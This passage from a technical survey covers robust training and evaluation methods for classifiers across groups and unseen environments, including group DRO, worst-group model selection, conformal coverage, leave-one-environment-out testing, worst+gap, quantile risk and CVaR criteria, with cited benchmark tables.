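| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO did no better on CelebA and less than a point better on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it did 17 points better, although both networks fitted the training data perfectly. Many different networks can fit the same data perfectly, and the two methods evidently produced different ones.

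Regularisation brings back the trade-off between groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy in its worst training group was 35.7%, while group DRO's was 97.5%. Comparing the two under the same regularisation exaggerates group DRO's advantage, because the settings that help group DRO hurt ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's gains were still large, though its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. Sampling every group equally often achieved most of the gain on Waterbirds (88.0%) and CelebA (83.3%) but none on MultiNLI (64.8%).

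Small groups still overfit more than large ones. In the group DRO network trained on Waterbirds with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. Like the constants in negative reward and regret, this term can change which group is worst but not which model minimizes an average loss. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

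Later work confirmed these gains but found limits. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report worst-group accuracies for group DRO of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, close to the original figures. They also changed the smallest CelebA group, blond men, so that none wore glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. Group DRO's guarantee covers new mixtures of the training groups, not changes within a group, and its worst-group accuracy on this test was only 59.8%. A method that also protects against small changes in the network's internal features within each group reached 72.1%.

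*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) points out that group DRO can overfit small groups, and reports consistently favourable results from retraining the final classification layer on a separate part of the training data. *Stylized Meta-Album* compared seven methods on eight image collections, grouped by class and style. Cutting every group to the same size was competitive with group DRO on nearly all of them. With 144 groups, ERM's worst-group accuracy was comparable to that of the other methods, perhaps because seeing each class in many styles makes a network rely less on any one style. A method's large advantage on Waterbirds or CelebA, which have four groups each, is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on problems with many groups.

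### Selection can matter more than the training method

Choosing among trained models also requires a criterion, which can have a larger effect than the training method. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured this for methods that need no group labels in training. Their method, JTT, first trains a network by ERM for a short time and collects the training cases it gets wrong. It then trains a second network with extra weight on those cases. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one to find the cases that need more weight.

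The researchers chose each method's hyperparameters twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies on the test data:

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
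| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

ERM selected by worst-group accuracy scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, higher than any of the three robust methods selected by average accuracy. Selecting JTT by worst-group rather than average accuracy raised its score by 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Replacing ERM with JTT, with both selected by worst-group accuracy, raised the score by 14 and 34 points. If a paper's proposed method is tuned by worst-group accuracy and its baseline by average accuracy, the gain attributed to the method could therefore come mainly from selection.

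The effect is large because choosing by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which let a network fit its training data closely. JTT becomes ERM when the extra weight is set to one, so choosing by average accuracy can also remove the method's effect.

Selecting models by worst-group accuracy has since become common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final model this way, even for methods that don't use group labels in training. This treats the methods equally, but requires some group labels for all of them. When there are none, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) selects by worst-class accuracy, which requires only task labels. That rule can miss low accuracy on a group within a class whose overall accuracy is high, such as blond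 men among all blond people.

Model selection is limited to the models that training produces. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, a method whose loss used no group information reached a mean accuracy of 89.9% but a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%, even with the robustness setting that had the best worst-group validation accuracy.

The validation set must also contain enough cases from the small groups. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues cut theirs to a tenth of its size (119 images) without harming JTT, but at a twentieth, JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 76.0%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a more extreme case, with only two validation images from the minority groups. A model that is right half the time on such images has a 25% chance of getting both right. With 20 such models making independent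 errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is 99.7%, and a wide search would probably select it. That study selected models by the unweighted average of the group accuracies, so having too few minority images can be a problem for that criterion as well as for worst-group accuracy.

### Many small groups and the three worst

With dozens of groups, worst-group validation accuracy can be too noisy for model selection. On hard datasets it is often zero for most hyperparameter settings, so an automatic search can't rank them. *Stylized Meta-Album* therefore proposes selecting by the average accuracy of the three worst groups, while still reporting worst-group accuracy on the test data.

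The experiment compared three selection rules for the method that cuts all groups to the same size. For each of six datasets and each number of groups, the researchers drew ten random selections of classes and styles, and trained with five random seeds on each, 50 runs in all. These are the worst-group test accuracies with eight classes and eight styles, which make 64 groups:

| Dataset | Chosen by average | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
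|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8 ± 2.1 | 21.5 ± 1.1 | 22.7 ± 2.3 |
| Birds | 85.3 ± 3.4 | 84.2 ± 3.2 | 94.2 ± 0.2 |
| Dogs | 31.2 ± 1.4 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 34.3 ± 1.4 |
| Plants | 64.3 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 1.0 |
| Aerial images | 56.9 ± 1.1 | 55.5 ± 1.6 | 59.1 ± 1.2 |
| Textures | 5.4 ± 0.8 | 4.3 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.0 |

The three-group rule beat the worst-group rule on every dataset except dogs. If we treat the standard errors as independent, its lead is clear for birds and plants, where it exceeds three standard errors, but is below two for the rest. These figures may overstate the evidence, because runs that share the same classes and styles are not independent, and ten selections are less informative than 50. With 16 groups, the three-group rule won on only three of the six datasets. With four groups, it is almost the same as average accuracy.

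The worst-group rule, which matches the test, also did worse than plain average accuracy on four of the six datasets with 64 groups. This is the same kind of exception as in parameter estimation, where using a less noisy criterion can give a result closer to the target than using the target itself. But averaging the three worst groups can hide a very weak one. If one model's three worst groups have accuracies of 40%, 70% and 70%, and another's have 55%, 56% and 57%, the three-group rule selects the first model, even though its worst group is 15 points lower. The three-group rule makes sense when validation groups are small and numerous, and the worst-group rule is better when each group has enough data for a reliable estimate.

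### Robust training and worst-group coverage

Some classifiers return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The test then measures *coverage*, which is how often the set contains the true label. In *conformal prediction*, the usual method, each candidate label gets a score, with higher scores for worse fits, and the set contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold. For 90% coverage, the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the true labels' scores on separate calibration data.

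*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* tests whether training for worst-group accuracy also improves the worst group's coverage. The researchers took image features from four pretrained networks and fitted a final layer to them by ERM or one of four robust methods, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They then used either one threshold for all groups or a separate threshold for each. With one of the networks and ERM, a single threshold covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. These are the results for Waterbirds, where the spread is the gap between the training methods with the highest and lowest worst-group coverage:

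| Pretrained network | ERM coverage, shared threshold | ERM coverage, separate thresholds | Spread, shared threshold | Spread, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 points | 2.4 points |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 points | 0.7 points |

On CelebA, setting a separate threshold for each group raised ERM's worst-group coverage from 80–82% to 88–89%. Training hardly affects coverage in this setup because each threshold is set from its own group's scores. If a group's calibration and test cases come from the same distribution, a new case is equally likely to have any rank among that group's scores, so about 90% of new cases fall below the threshold whether the scores are good or bad.

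With a shared threshold $q$, training does matter, but through the difference between groups. Let the worst group make up a share $\pi$ of the calibration data, and let $F_w(q)$ and $F_o(q)$ be the coverage in that group and in all the others together. The threshold makes $\pi F_w(q)+(1-\pi)F_o(q)=0.9$, and rearranging gives

$$0.9-F_w(q)=(1-\pi)\big[F_o(q)-F_w(q)\big].$$

A model can therefore improve in its worst group and still cover it less often, if it improves more elsewhere. Suppose the worst group is so small that the majority alone determines the threshold. Let the score be $1-p$ for the true label, spread evenly over a range that differs by group and model. These two models are invented:

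| Model | Majority scores | Minority scores | Minority cross-entropy | Minority accuracy | Shared threshold | Minority coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.74 | 56% | 0.72 | 80% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.39 | 83% | 0.18 | 30% |

The second model has a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy, but its confidence on the majority group is so high that the threshold becomes too strict for the minority. Nothing this severe occurred in the real experiments. In seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, the training method with the best worst-group accuracy had a coverage shortfall that was not significantly larger than the smallest shortfall among the methods.

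The study's title also slightly overstates its results. In all eight combinations, the training method with the best coverage under a shared threshold has worst-group coverage within two points of ERM with separate thresholds. The advantage of separate thresholds is that they work with any of the training methods and need no retraining. The robust methods were also weaker than usual, because most of the experiments refitted only the last layer. With ResNet-50 features, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 65.4% on Waterbirds, compared with a published 91.4%. When the researchers retrained the whole ResNet-50, coverage still varied by 24.9 points across three training objectives with a shared threshold, and by 0.4 points with separate ones.

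Coverage also doesn't measure how useful the sets are. Both tasks have two labels, so a set that contains both always includes the correct one but gives the user no information. With CLIP features on Waterbirds, separate thresholds increased the average size of ERM's sets in the worst group from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, while the best robust method's sets averaged 1.16. Robust training gave smaller sets than ERM in five of the six combinations where the researchers could compare them, but they call this only a tendency because each combination had so few methods. A test of prediction sets should therefore report the worst group's set size next to its coverage.

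## Judging performance in environments never seen in training

A test on the training environments covers every mixture of them, but a new hospital is usually not a mixture of old ones. Researchers have to withhold whole environments from training to find out how well a method works in a new one.

### What leave-one-environment-out testing measures

In a *leave-one-environment-out* test with $N$ environments, the researcher trains the method $N$ times. Each time, a different environment $e_n$ stays out of the training data, and the researcher measures the new model's error there. If $\hat f^{-n}$ is the model trained without $e_n$, the test produces the errors

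$$r_n=R_{e_n}(\hat f^{-n}),\qquad n=1,\dots,N.$$

Each of these errors comes from a different model, so the largest $r_n$ describes how the training method performs with $N-1$ environments, not the maximum risk of any single predictor. People normally train the final model on all $N$ environments, so it is not one of the tested models, and no environment is left to test it on.

The three-environment simulation with the bent lines shows how much this can matter. Withholding one environment leaves two, and with two environments ERM and MaxRM have the same ideal solution there, halfway between the true lines. The two methods therefore get identical scores:

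| Withheld environment | Slopes from either method | Risk in the withheld environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11/4, 3/4) | 56.58 |
| 2 | (1, 5/2) | 21.58 |
| 3 | (5/4, 9/4) | 8.58 |

The ideal ERM predictor trained on all three environments has a maximum risk of 25.29 across them, while the ideal MaxRM predictor has a maximum risk of 16.58. The leave-one-out test cannot detect this difference. Three environments is an extreme case, and the models fitted in the test resemble the final model more closely as the number of environments $N$ grows.

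The models in the test can also differ in their settings. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, note that DomainBed runs a separate search for each withheld environment, with 60 trained models per search, although a deployed model can have only one set of settings. They recommend testing every trained model on several withheld environments at once, which also makes it harder to tune a model to its test data. On three environments of NICO++, a photo dataset with different backgrounds, choosing the settings by test accuracy raised the average accuracy by 1.26 points with one test environment per model, but by 0.72 points with three. Another advantage is that the largest error then belongs to a single model. However, fewer environments remain for training.

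A withheld environment may not be new to the model either, because most image classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues found that on OfficeHome, refitting only the last layer of such a network on the training environments gave higher accuracy (67.9%) than retraining the whole network (65.5%), so much of the performance must come from the pretraining. When the network was pretrained on images without labels, refitting the last layer gave 43.4% and retraining the whole network gave 57.3%. They therefore advise comparing methods on networks pretrained without labels or trained from scratch.

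The intended use determines what should be new in the test. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises analysts to decide first whether the model will meet new patients, devices or centres, and to split the data accordingly. Even with the right split, the test can give the model information it would not have in use. In plant breeding, an environment is typically one location in one year, and the usual test gives the model the conditions observed in the withheld environment. *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments* (2025) argues that this is not a realistic prediction task. A breeder choosing varieties for next year cannot have measured next year's weather. The paper suggests using values that describe the location rather than the particular year.

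Leave-one-environment-out testing involves no random split, which *Beyond the Fold* (2026) counts as an advantage for software that recognises facial movements. But that study has only five datasets, and they differ greatly. The upper lip is raised in 64.8% of one dataset and 1.1% of another, so a low score may partly reflect how rare a movement is. *Model validation in machine learning* describes the uncertainty of leave-one-centre-out estimates as very high when there are few centres, and avoiding a random split does not reduce that uncertainty.

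### The worst error plus the gap

Researchers usually average the $N$ errors. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose a different summary, which they call *worst+gap*:

$$\max_n r_n+\frac{\max_n r_n-\min_n r_n}{N-2}.$$

Worst+gap is the highest environment error plus half the difference between the highest and lowest errors. A method with errors of 0.15, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30 has an average error of 0.2175 and a worst+gap of $0.30+0.15/2=0.375$. Another method with errors of 0.21, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 has the same average, but its worst+gap is only $0.23+0.02/2=0.24$.

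To compare the two summaries, Hwang and colleagues needed datasets where they could compute the true maximum. They started from coloured digits with two classes and flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that uses only a digit's shape is wrong 25% of the time in every environment. They made 101 environments, with $e=0,0.01,\dots,1$, where $e$ is the share of images whose colour disagrees with the label. A model that uses only colour is always wrong at one end of this range.

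The algorithms received between 4 and 24 of these environments, most with $e$ between 0.8 and 0.9 and a minority with $e$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Hwang and colleagues ran the 14 DomainBed algorithms with default settings and three random seeds, and calculated the leave-one-out summaries. They then trained each algorithm on all the given environments and found its true maximum error over all 101 environments.

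They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the algorithms identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite order. These are the correlations with the true maximum for the smallest and largest sets of given environments:

| Given environments | Majority to minority | Worst+gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3:1 | 0.419 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 4:1 | 0.596 | 0.299 |
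| 6 | 5:1 | 0.600 | −0.458 |
| 16 | 3:1 | 0.764 | 0.540 |
| 20 | 4:1 | 0.905 | 0.721 |
| 24 | 5:1 | 0.792 | 0.235 |

In the third row, algorithms with a lower average error tended to have a higher true maximum. Two idealised models show how the average can fail in that setting. A colour-only model has errors between 0.10 and 0.20 in the five majority environments and 0.90 in the sixth, for an average of 0.275. A shape-only model averages 0.25. The averages differ by only 0.025, but the true maximum is 1.00 for the colour-only model and 0.25 for the shape-only model. Worst+gap separates the two models because it is 1.10 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

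The exact correlations are uncertain. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 14 algorithms has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so −0.458 alone is weak evidence of a truly negative relation. Worst+gap had the higher correlation in all 12 settings, which is more convincing.

Worst+gap's advantage was smaller on more realistic data. Hwang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the four environments of PACS and the four of VLCS, another photo benchmark. The algorithms received four or eight of the resulting 64 environments per dataset. Worst+gap had the higher Spearman correlation in all 12 runs, but often only slightly, with an average of 0.71 compared with 0.64.

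A more practical test is to use each measure to choose one algorithm. In 36 cases with coloured digits (12 settings with three seeds each), the algorithm with the lowest average error was truly the best in 9. Hwang and colleagues report that worst+gap picked the best algorithm in 25, although their list of selections shows 26. Choosing by the average could give a true maximum error about 70 points above the best algorithm's, while choosing by worst+gap raised it hardly at all. On a similar dataset of coloured cat and dog photos, the increases were 39.3 points for the average and 10.1 for worst+gap.

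Group DRO was best in 28 of the 36 cases, so always choosing it would have done slightly better than worst+gap, which selected group DRO 30 times and VREx six times. These selections are less surprising given that group DRO minimises the worst training risk and VREx penalises differences between training risks, much like the two terms of worst+gap. The 36 cases therefore show that worst+gap can identify two suitable methods on one kind of data, but they give little evidence of how well it would choose among a wider range of winners. They are also the clearest evidence that average leave-one-out scores can hide the benefit of robust training, since the average selected group DRO only eight times.

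### What the theory behind worst+gap supports

Hwang and colleagues justify the formula with two theorems, both about a single fixed model. The first assumes that the model's risks in different environments are independent draws from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$. The largest of $N$ risks is below $b$ by $(b-a)/(N+1)$ on average. The theorem estimates $b$ by multiplying the largest risk by $(N+1)/N$, and this gap appears only in the error term.

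A short calculation gives the gap a better justification. The expected gap between the largest and smallest of the $N$ risks is $(b-a)(N-1)/(N+1)$. The estimate

$$\max_n r_n+\frac{\max_n r_n-\min_n r_n}{N-1}$$

is therefore right on average for uniform risks. It differs from worst+gap only in dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N-2$, and gives 0.35 for the four errors above.

The second theorem gives worst+gap as an upper bound on the true maximum. It assumes that the largest observed risk is within $(b-a)/N$ of $b$ and the smallest within $(b-a)/N$ of $a$. With four independent uniform risks, both conditions hold only 43% of the time. The bound can still hold when they fail, but it holds only 70% of the time overall. If a few rare environments are much worse than the rest, four observed environments will usually include none of them, and the bound will be too low.

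Neither theorem directly covers the leave-one-out errors, because these come from $N$ models. To apply the theorems to them, Hwang and colleagues assume that an extra training environment never raises the maximum risk. This assumption can be false for ERM. In the bent-line simulation, ERM trained on environments 1 and 2 has a maximum risk of 16.58 over all three environments. Adding environment 3 to the training data raises it to 25.29.

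The formula also has some awkward properties:

- If the lowest of the four errors falls from 0.15 to 0.05, worst+gap rises from 0.375 to 0.425, although no error has increased.
- It can exceed 100%. ERM's accuracies on the original three environments of Colored MNIST give a worst+gap of 153%. This still works for ranking but is useless as an estimate of an error rate.
- Its protection against misleading features can disappear with more data. Suppose all given environments have $e$ between 0.8 and 0.9. The colour-only model has errors from 0.10 to 0.20, so its worst+gap is 0.30 with three environments but 0.233 with five. The shape-only model always gets 0.25 and loses once there are five.

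Hwang and colleagues checked whether both terms are necessary. These are the Spearman correlations for each term alone and for the sum:

| Dataset | Worst error only | Gap only | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.749 | 0.694 | 0.720 |
| Coloured cats and dogs | 0.556 | 0.662 | 0.641 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 0.454 | 0.460 | 0.632 |

The worst error alone did best on the digits, the gap alone on the cats and dogs, and worst+gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The gap alone is a risky criterion because a model that guesses at random has almost no gap. Worst+gap never came last, which is a reasonable argument for reporting it next to the worst error, but three artificial datasets are not enough evidence to replace the worst error with it.

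### How many environments a benchmark needs

DomainBed's seven datasets have three to six environments each. The number varies more in WILDS, from five hospitals in Camelyon17 to 323 camera locations in iWildCam and 120,084 groups of molecules in OGB-MolPCBA. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) report these counts in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* and argue that DomainBed's algorithms perform so similarly because they have too few environments to learn from.

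Their theorem describes an extreme situation in which the learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments. There are $m$ possible inputs, and each environment assigns its own labels to them at random. More patients from the same hospital then only confirm that hospital's labels, and the learner must see other hospitals to find out which label is more common overall. For every learning algorithm, there is some distribution of environments that gives it an expected excess error of at least

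$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right).$$

The excess is relative to the best possible classifier, $c$ is an unspecified constant, and $h$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the label probabilities are from 50:50. If the probabilities are close to 50:50, the square root applies, and halving the bound takes four times as many environments. Similarly, estimating a coin's probability of heads twice as precisely takes four times as many tosses.

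The theorem implies that more data from the same few environments cannot replace data from more environments. A benchmark designer can't use it to calculate how many environments are enough, because $c$ is unknown and real environments may be much more alike than the ones in the proof. The theorem also applies only when there are at least as many environments as the model class's VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is huge for neural networks. Wang, Wu and Zhang say that the theorem predicts the failure of future algorithms on Colored MNIST, but that dataset has only two training environments and so doesn't meet the theorem's stated conditions. The bound is on the average error over environments, so it doesn't establish how many are needed to approach the lowest possible worst-environment error.

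In the experiments, nine algorithms were trained on up to 192 versions of Colored MNIST, each with a different link between colour and label. The test environment had no such link. The best possible accuracy was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were wrong.

| Training environments | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.2% | 66.9% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
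| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Wang, Wu and Zhang kept the number of images per environment fixed, so the total amount of training data grew with the number of environments. Their test environment is also in the middle of the range, where ERM and group DRO are practically equal. On similar data, Hwang and colleagues found large differences between algorithms in the worst of 101 environments. Testing in a single moderate environment therefore cannot show whether robust training helps, however many environments the training data contain.

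The worst error is also hard to interpret when the test has few environments. Suppose a fixed model's risks in $N$ test environments and one new environment are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the $N+1$ risks is equally likely to be the largest, so the new environment is worse than every test environment with probability $1/(N+1)$. That probability is 20% with four test environments and 5% with 19. A benchmark with four environments should list all four errors, because no summary of them can describe rare failures.

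### A high quantile of the risks

The maximum over all possible environments may be too pessimistic as a goal. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object that it tends to produce overly conservative predictors, protected against cases that are unlikely in practice. They treat environments as random draws from a distribution $\mathbb Q$ and use the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk:

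$$q_\alpha(f)=\inf\big\{t:\ P_{e\sim\mathbb Q}\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, this is the smallest value that the risk does not exceed in at least 90% of environments. With $\alpha=1$, it is the maximum risk, ignoring environments that have probability zero.

The matching objective is to minimise $q_\alpha(f)$, which Eastwood and colleagues call quantile risk minimisation. Their algorithm, EQRM, smooths the distribution of the training risks and minimises a quantile of the smoothed curve. Smoothing extends the curve beyond the largest training risk, so the algorithm allows for environments worse than those in training. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM favours predictors whose risk is the same in every environment.

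This extrapolation helped on Colored MNIST when the colours matched the labels in both training environments but were mostly reversed in the test environment. EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 29.0% for group DRO and 27.9% for ERM. The test environment is not a mixture of the training environments, so group DRO's guarantee does not cover it. Group DRO did well in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, where at least one training environment had reversed colours. EQRM's accuracy was only 53.4% when it did not start from a network trained by ERM.

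Eastwood and colleagues also tested the methods on the 48 withheld camera locations of iWildCam, after training on 243 others. The table shows the quantiles of the cross-environment risks:

| Method | Mean | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.50$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
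| EQRM, $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile gave the lowest 90% quantile, and training for the 99% quantile gave the lowest 99% quantile and the lowest maximum. At the three lower levels tested, training for a quantile did not give the lowest value of that quantile. Group DRO had a higher maximum than ERM in the new locations, although it was trained to minimise the maximum over the training locations. The table has no error bars, and the 99% quantile of 48 values is nearly the same as their maximum.

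On OGB-MolPCBA, ERM had the lowest mean risk, 0.051, but its maximum risk was 16.04, compared with 7.16 for EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$. The environments contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the maximum could come from a handful of molecules. At the 99% quantile, the risks were nearly equal, at 0.49 for ERM and 0.46 for EQRM.

The quantile is less pessimistic than the worst-environment error because it ignores the worst $1-\alpha$ of environments, however large their errors. A model with 100% error in one hospital out of twenty can therefore have the same 90% quantile as one with 30% error there. For the quantile to predict future performance, the training, test and future environments must be independent draws from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They suggest drawing 100 American hospitals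 at random before deploying a system nationwide.

Estimating a high quantile also takes many test environments. The largest of $N$ independent risks is at least the $\alpha$-quantile with probability $1-\alpha^N$ or more. For the largest observed risk to serve as a 95% upper confidence limit on the quantile, $N$ must be at least 29 for $\alpha=0.9$, 59 for $\alpha=0.95$ and 299 for $\alpha=0.99$. Noise in the individual risks adds to the uncertainty. For this reason, Eastwood and colleagues report only averages for DomainBed.

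### The worst subpopulation above a given size

Environments with known labels are not the only way to divide people. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the tested population. The analyst chooses the attributes $Z$ that may define it, such as age and race. With $\mu(Z)$ for the expected loss among people with attributes $Z$, the criterion is

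$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\alpha}\mathbb E_Q[\mu(Z)]=\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal Q_\alpha$ contains the permitted subpopulations and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The second form shows that $W_\alpha$ is the average of the highest $\alpha$ share of the values $\mu(Z)$, known in finance as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

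If $Z$ records only the hospital, and four equally large hospitals have errors of 0.15, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30, then $W_{0.25}$ is the highest error, 0.30. $W_{0.5}$ is the average of the two highest errors, 0.26, and $W_1$ is the overall average, 0.2175. One can also set a limit on the loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ for which $W_\alpha$ stays within it. For a limit of 0.26, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the loss is acceptable on every subpopulation containing at least half the patients.

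The matching objective minimises the same quantity in training, and CVaR DRO does this when each case counts as its own subgroup. The result depends heavily on the choice of $Z$. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 10% of patients, purely by chance. If $Z$ includes the outcome, the worst tenth is the misclassified patients, and $W_{0.1}$ is 100%. If $Z$ is the hospital and all hospitals are alike, $W_{0.1}$ is 10%. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) makes the same distinction between the tail of individual losses and the tail of expected risks across subgroups. The second is usually more relevant to whether a model performs badly on a group.

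Nobody observes $\mu(Z)$, so Li and colleagues estimate it with a model that predicts the loss from $Z$. They then compute $W_\alpha$ on separate data and correct it by the average prediction error among cases in the estimated worst group. They rotate the roles of the two parts of the data and also provide a confidence interval. A smaller $\alpha$ requires more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that estimating a CVaR can take $1/\alpha$ times as many observations as estimating a mean to the same accuracy, or 20 times as many for $\alpha=0.05$.

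Li and colleagues tried the criterion on satellite images of land use. They had four models with similar accuracy on images from 2003 to 2013, and later checked them on images from 2016 to 2018:

| Model | Loss, earlier images | Loss, later images | Loss, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
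| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

The DenseNet trained by IRM had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but CLIP WiSE-FT, which uses a network pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the lowest $W_\alpha$ on them. CLIP WiSE-FT also had the lowest loss and highest accuracy on the later images, overall and in Africa. Choosing by $W_\alpha$ would therefore have picked the model that did best later, as one would want from such a test, but this is one success with four models. The guarantee doesn't cover later years, because new images are not a subpopulation of the old ones.

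The criterion $W_\alpha$ avoids undue pessimism by leaving out groups smaller than $\alpha$, and the analyst can choose $\alpha$ based on the size of the groups that need protection. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues point to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. At that size, the worst-case loss of the four models they compared was up to six times the average, so the result can still be worrying when small groups are excluded. Unlike a quantile, $W_\alpha$ also reflects how bad the worst cases are.

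### The worst loss within a distance of the data

One can also limit how far the new distribution may be from the tested one. With $P$ for the tested distribution, $D$ for a measure of distance and $\rho$ for the radius, the criterion is

$$\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\big[\ell(Y,f(X))\big].$$

The matching training objective is distributionally robust optimisation with the same distance and radius as the test. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) lists this criterion alongside CVaR for cases where mean performance is not informative enough.

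Some distances permit only reweighting. For the four hospitals, Hu and colleagues' limit on the weights requires the mean of $(\text{weight}-1)^2$ to be at most $\delta$. If no weight becomes negative, the worst weighted error is the average error plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of the errors. With $\delta=0.5$ this is $0.2175+0.707\times0.054\approx0.256$, and with $\delta=3$ the worst weighted error reaches its maximum of 0.30. The first value is close to $W_{0.5}$, but "any group with at least half the patients" is much easier to explain to a hospital than "$\delta=0.5$".

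The two approaches are closely related. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) treats CVaR as one member of a family of worst reweightings of subgroups, in which no subgroup's weight can grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Li and colleagues show that combining $W_\alpha$ over many sizes can represent essentially any worst case over reweightings. The choice between reweighting subgroups and reweighting single cases matters more than the formula. Hu and colleagues' first theorem implies that reweighting single cases adds nothing to a comparison of error rates.

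Reweighting cannot produce patients unlike any in the test data, but Wasserstein distances can account for them by allowing the inputs themselves to change, as when a new device reads every blood pressure slightly too high. The analyst must decide how heavily to penalize each change, and the guarantee holds only if the new environment is within the radius. In the CelebA test with glasses, a method that protected against small changes within groups beat group DRO, which suggests that allowing for changes in the inputs can help.

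A smaller radius makes the criterion less pessimistic, but an analyst cannot tell from one population's data how far away the next will be. Li and colleagues object that researchers often choose such distances for mathematical convenience, and that training on them tends to give overly conservative models. With several environments, the analyst can at least measure the distances between them and check whether the chosen radius would have covered each withheld environment.
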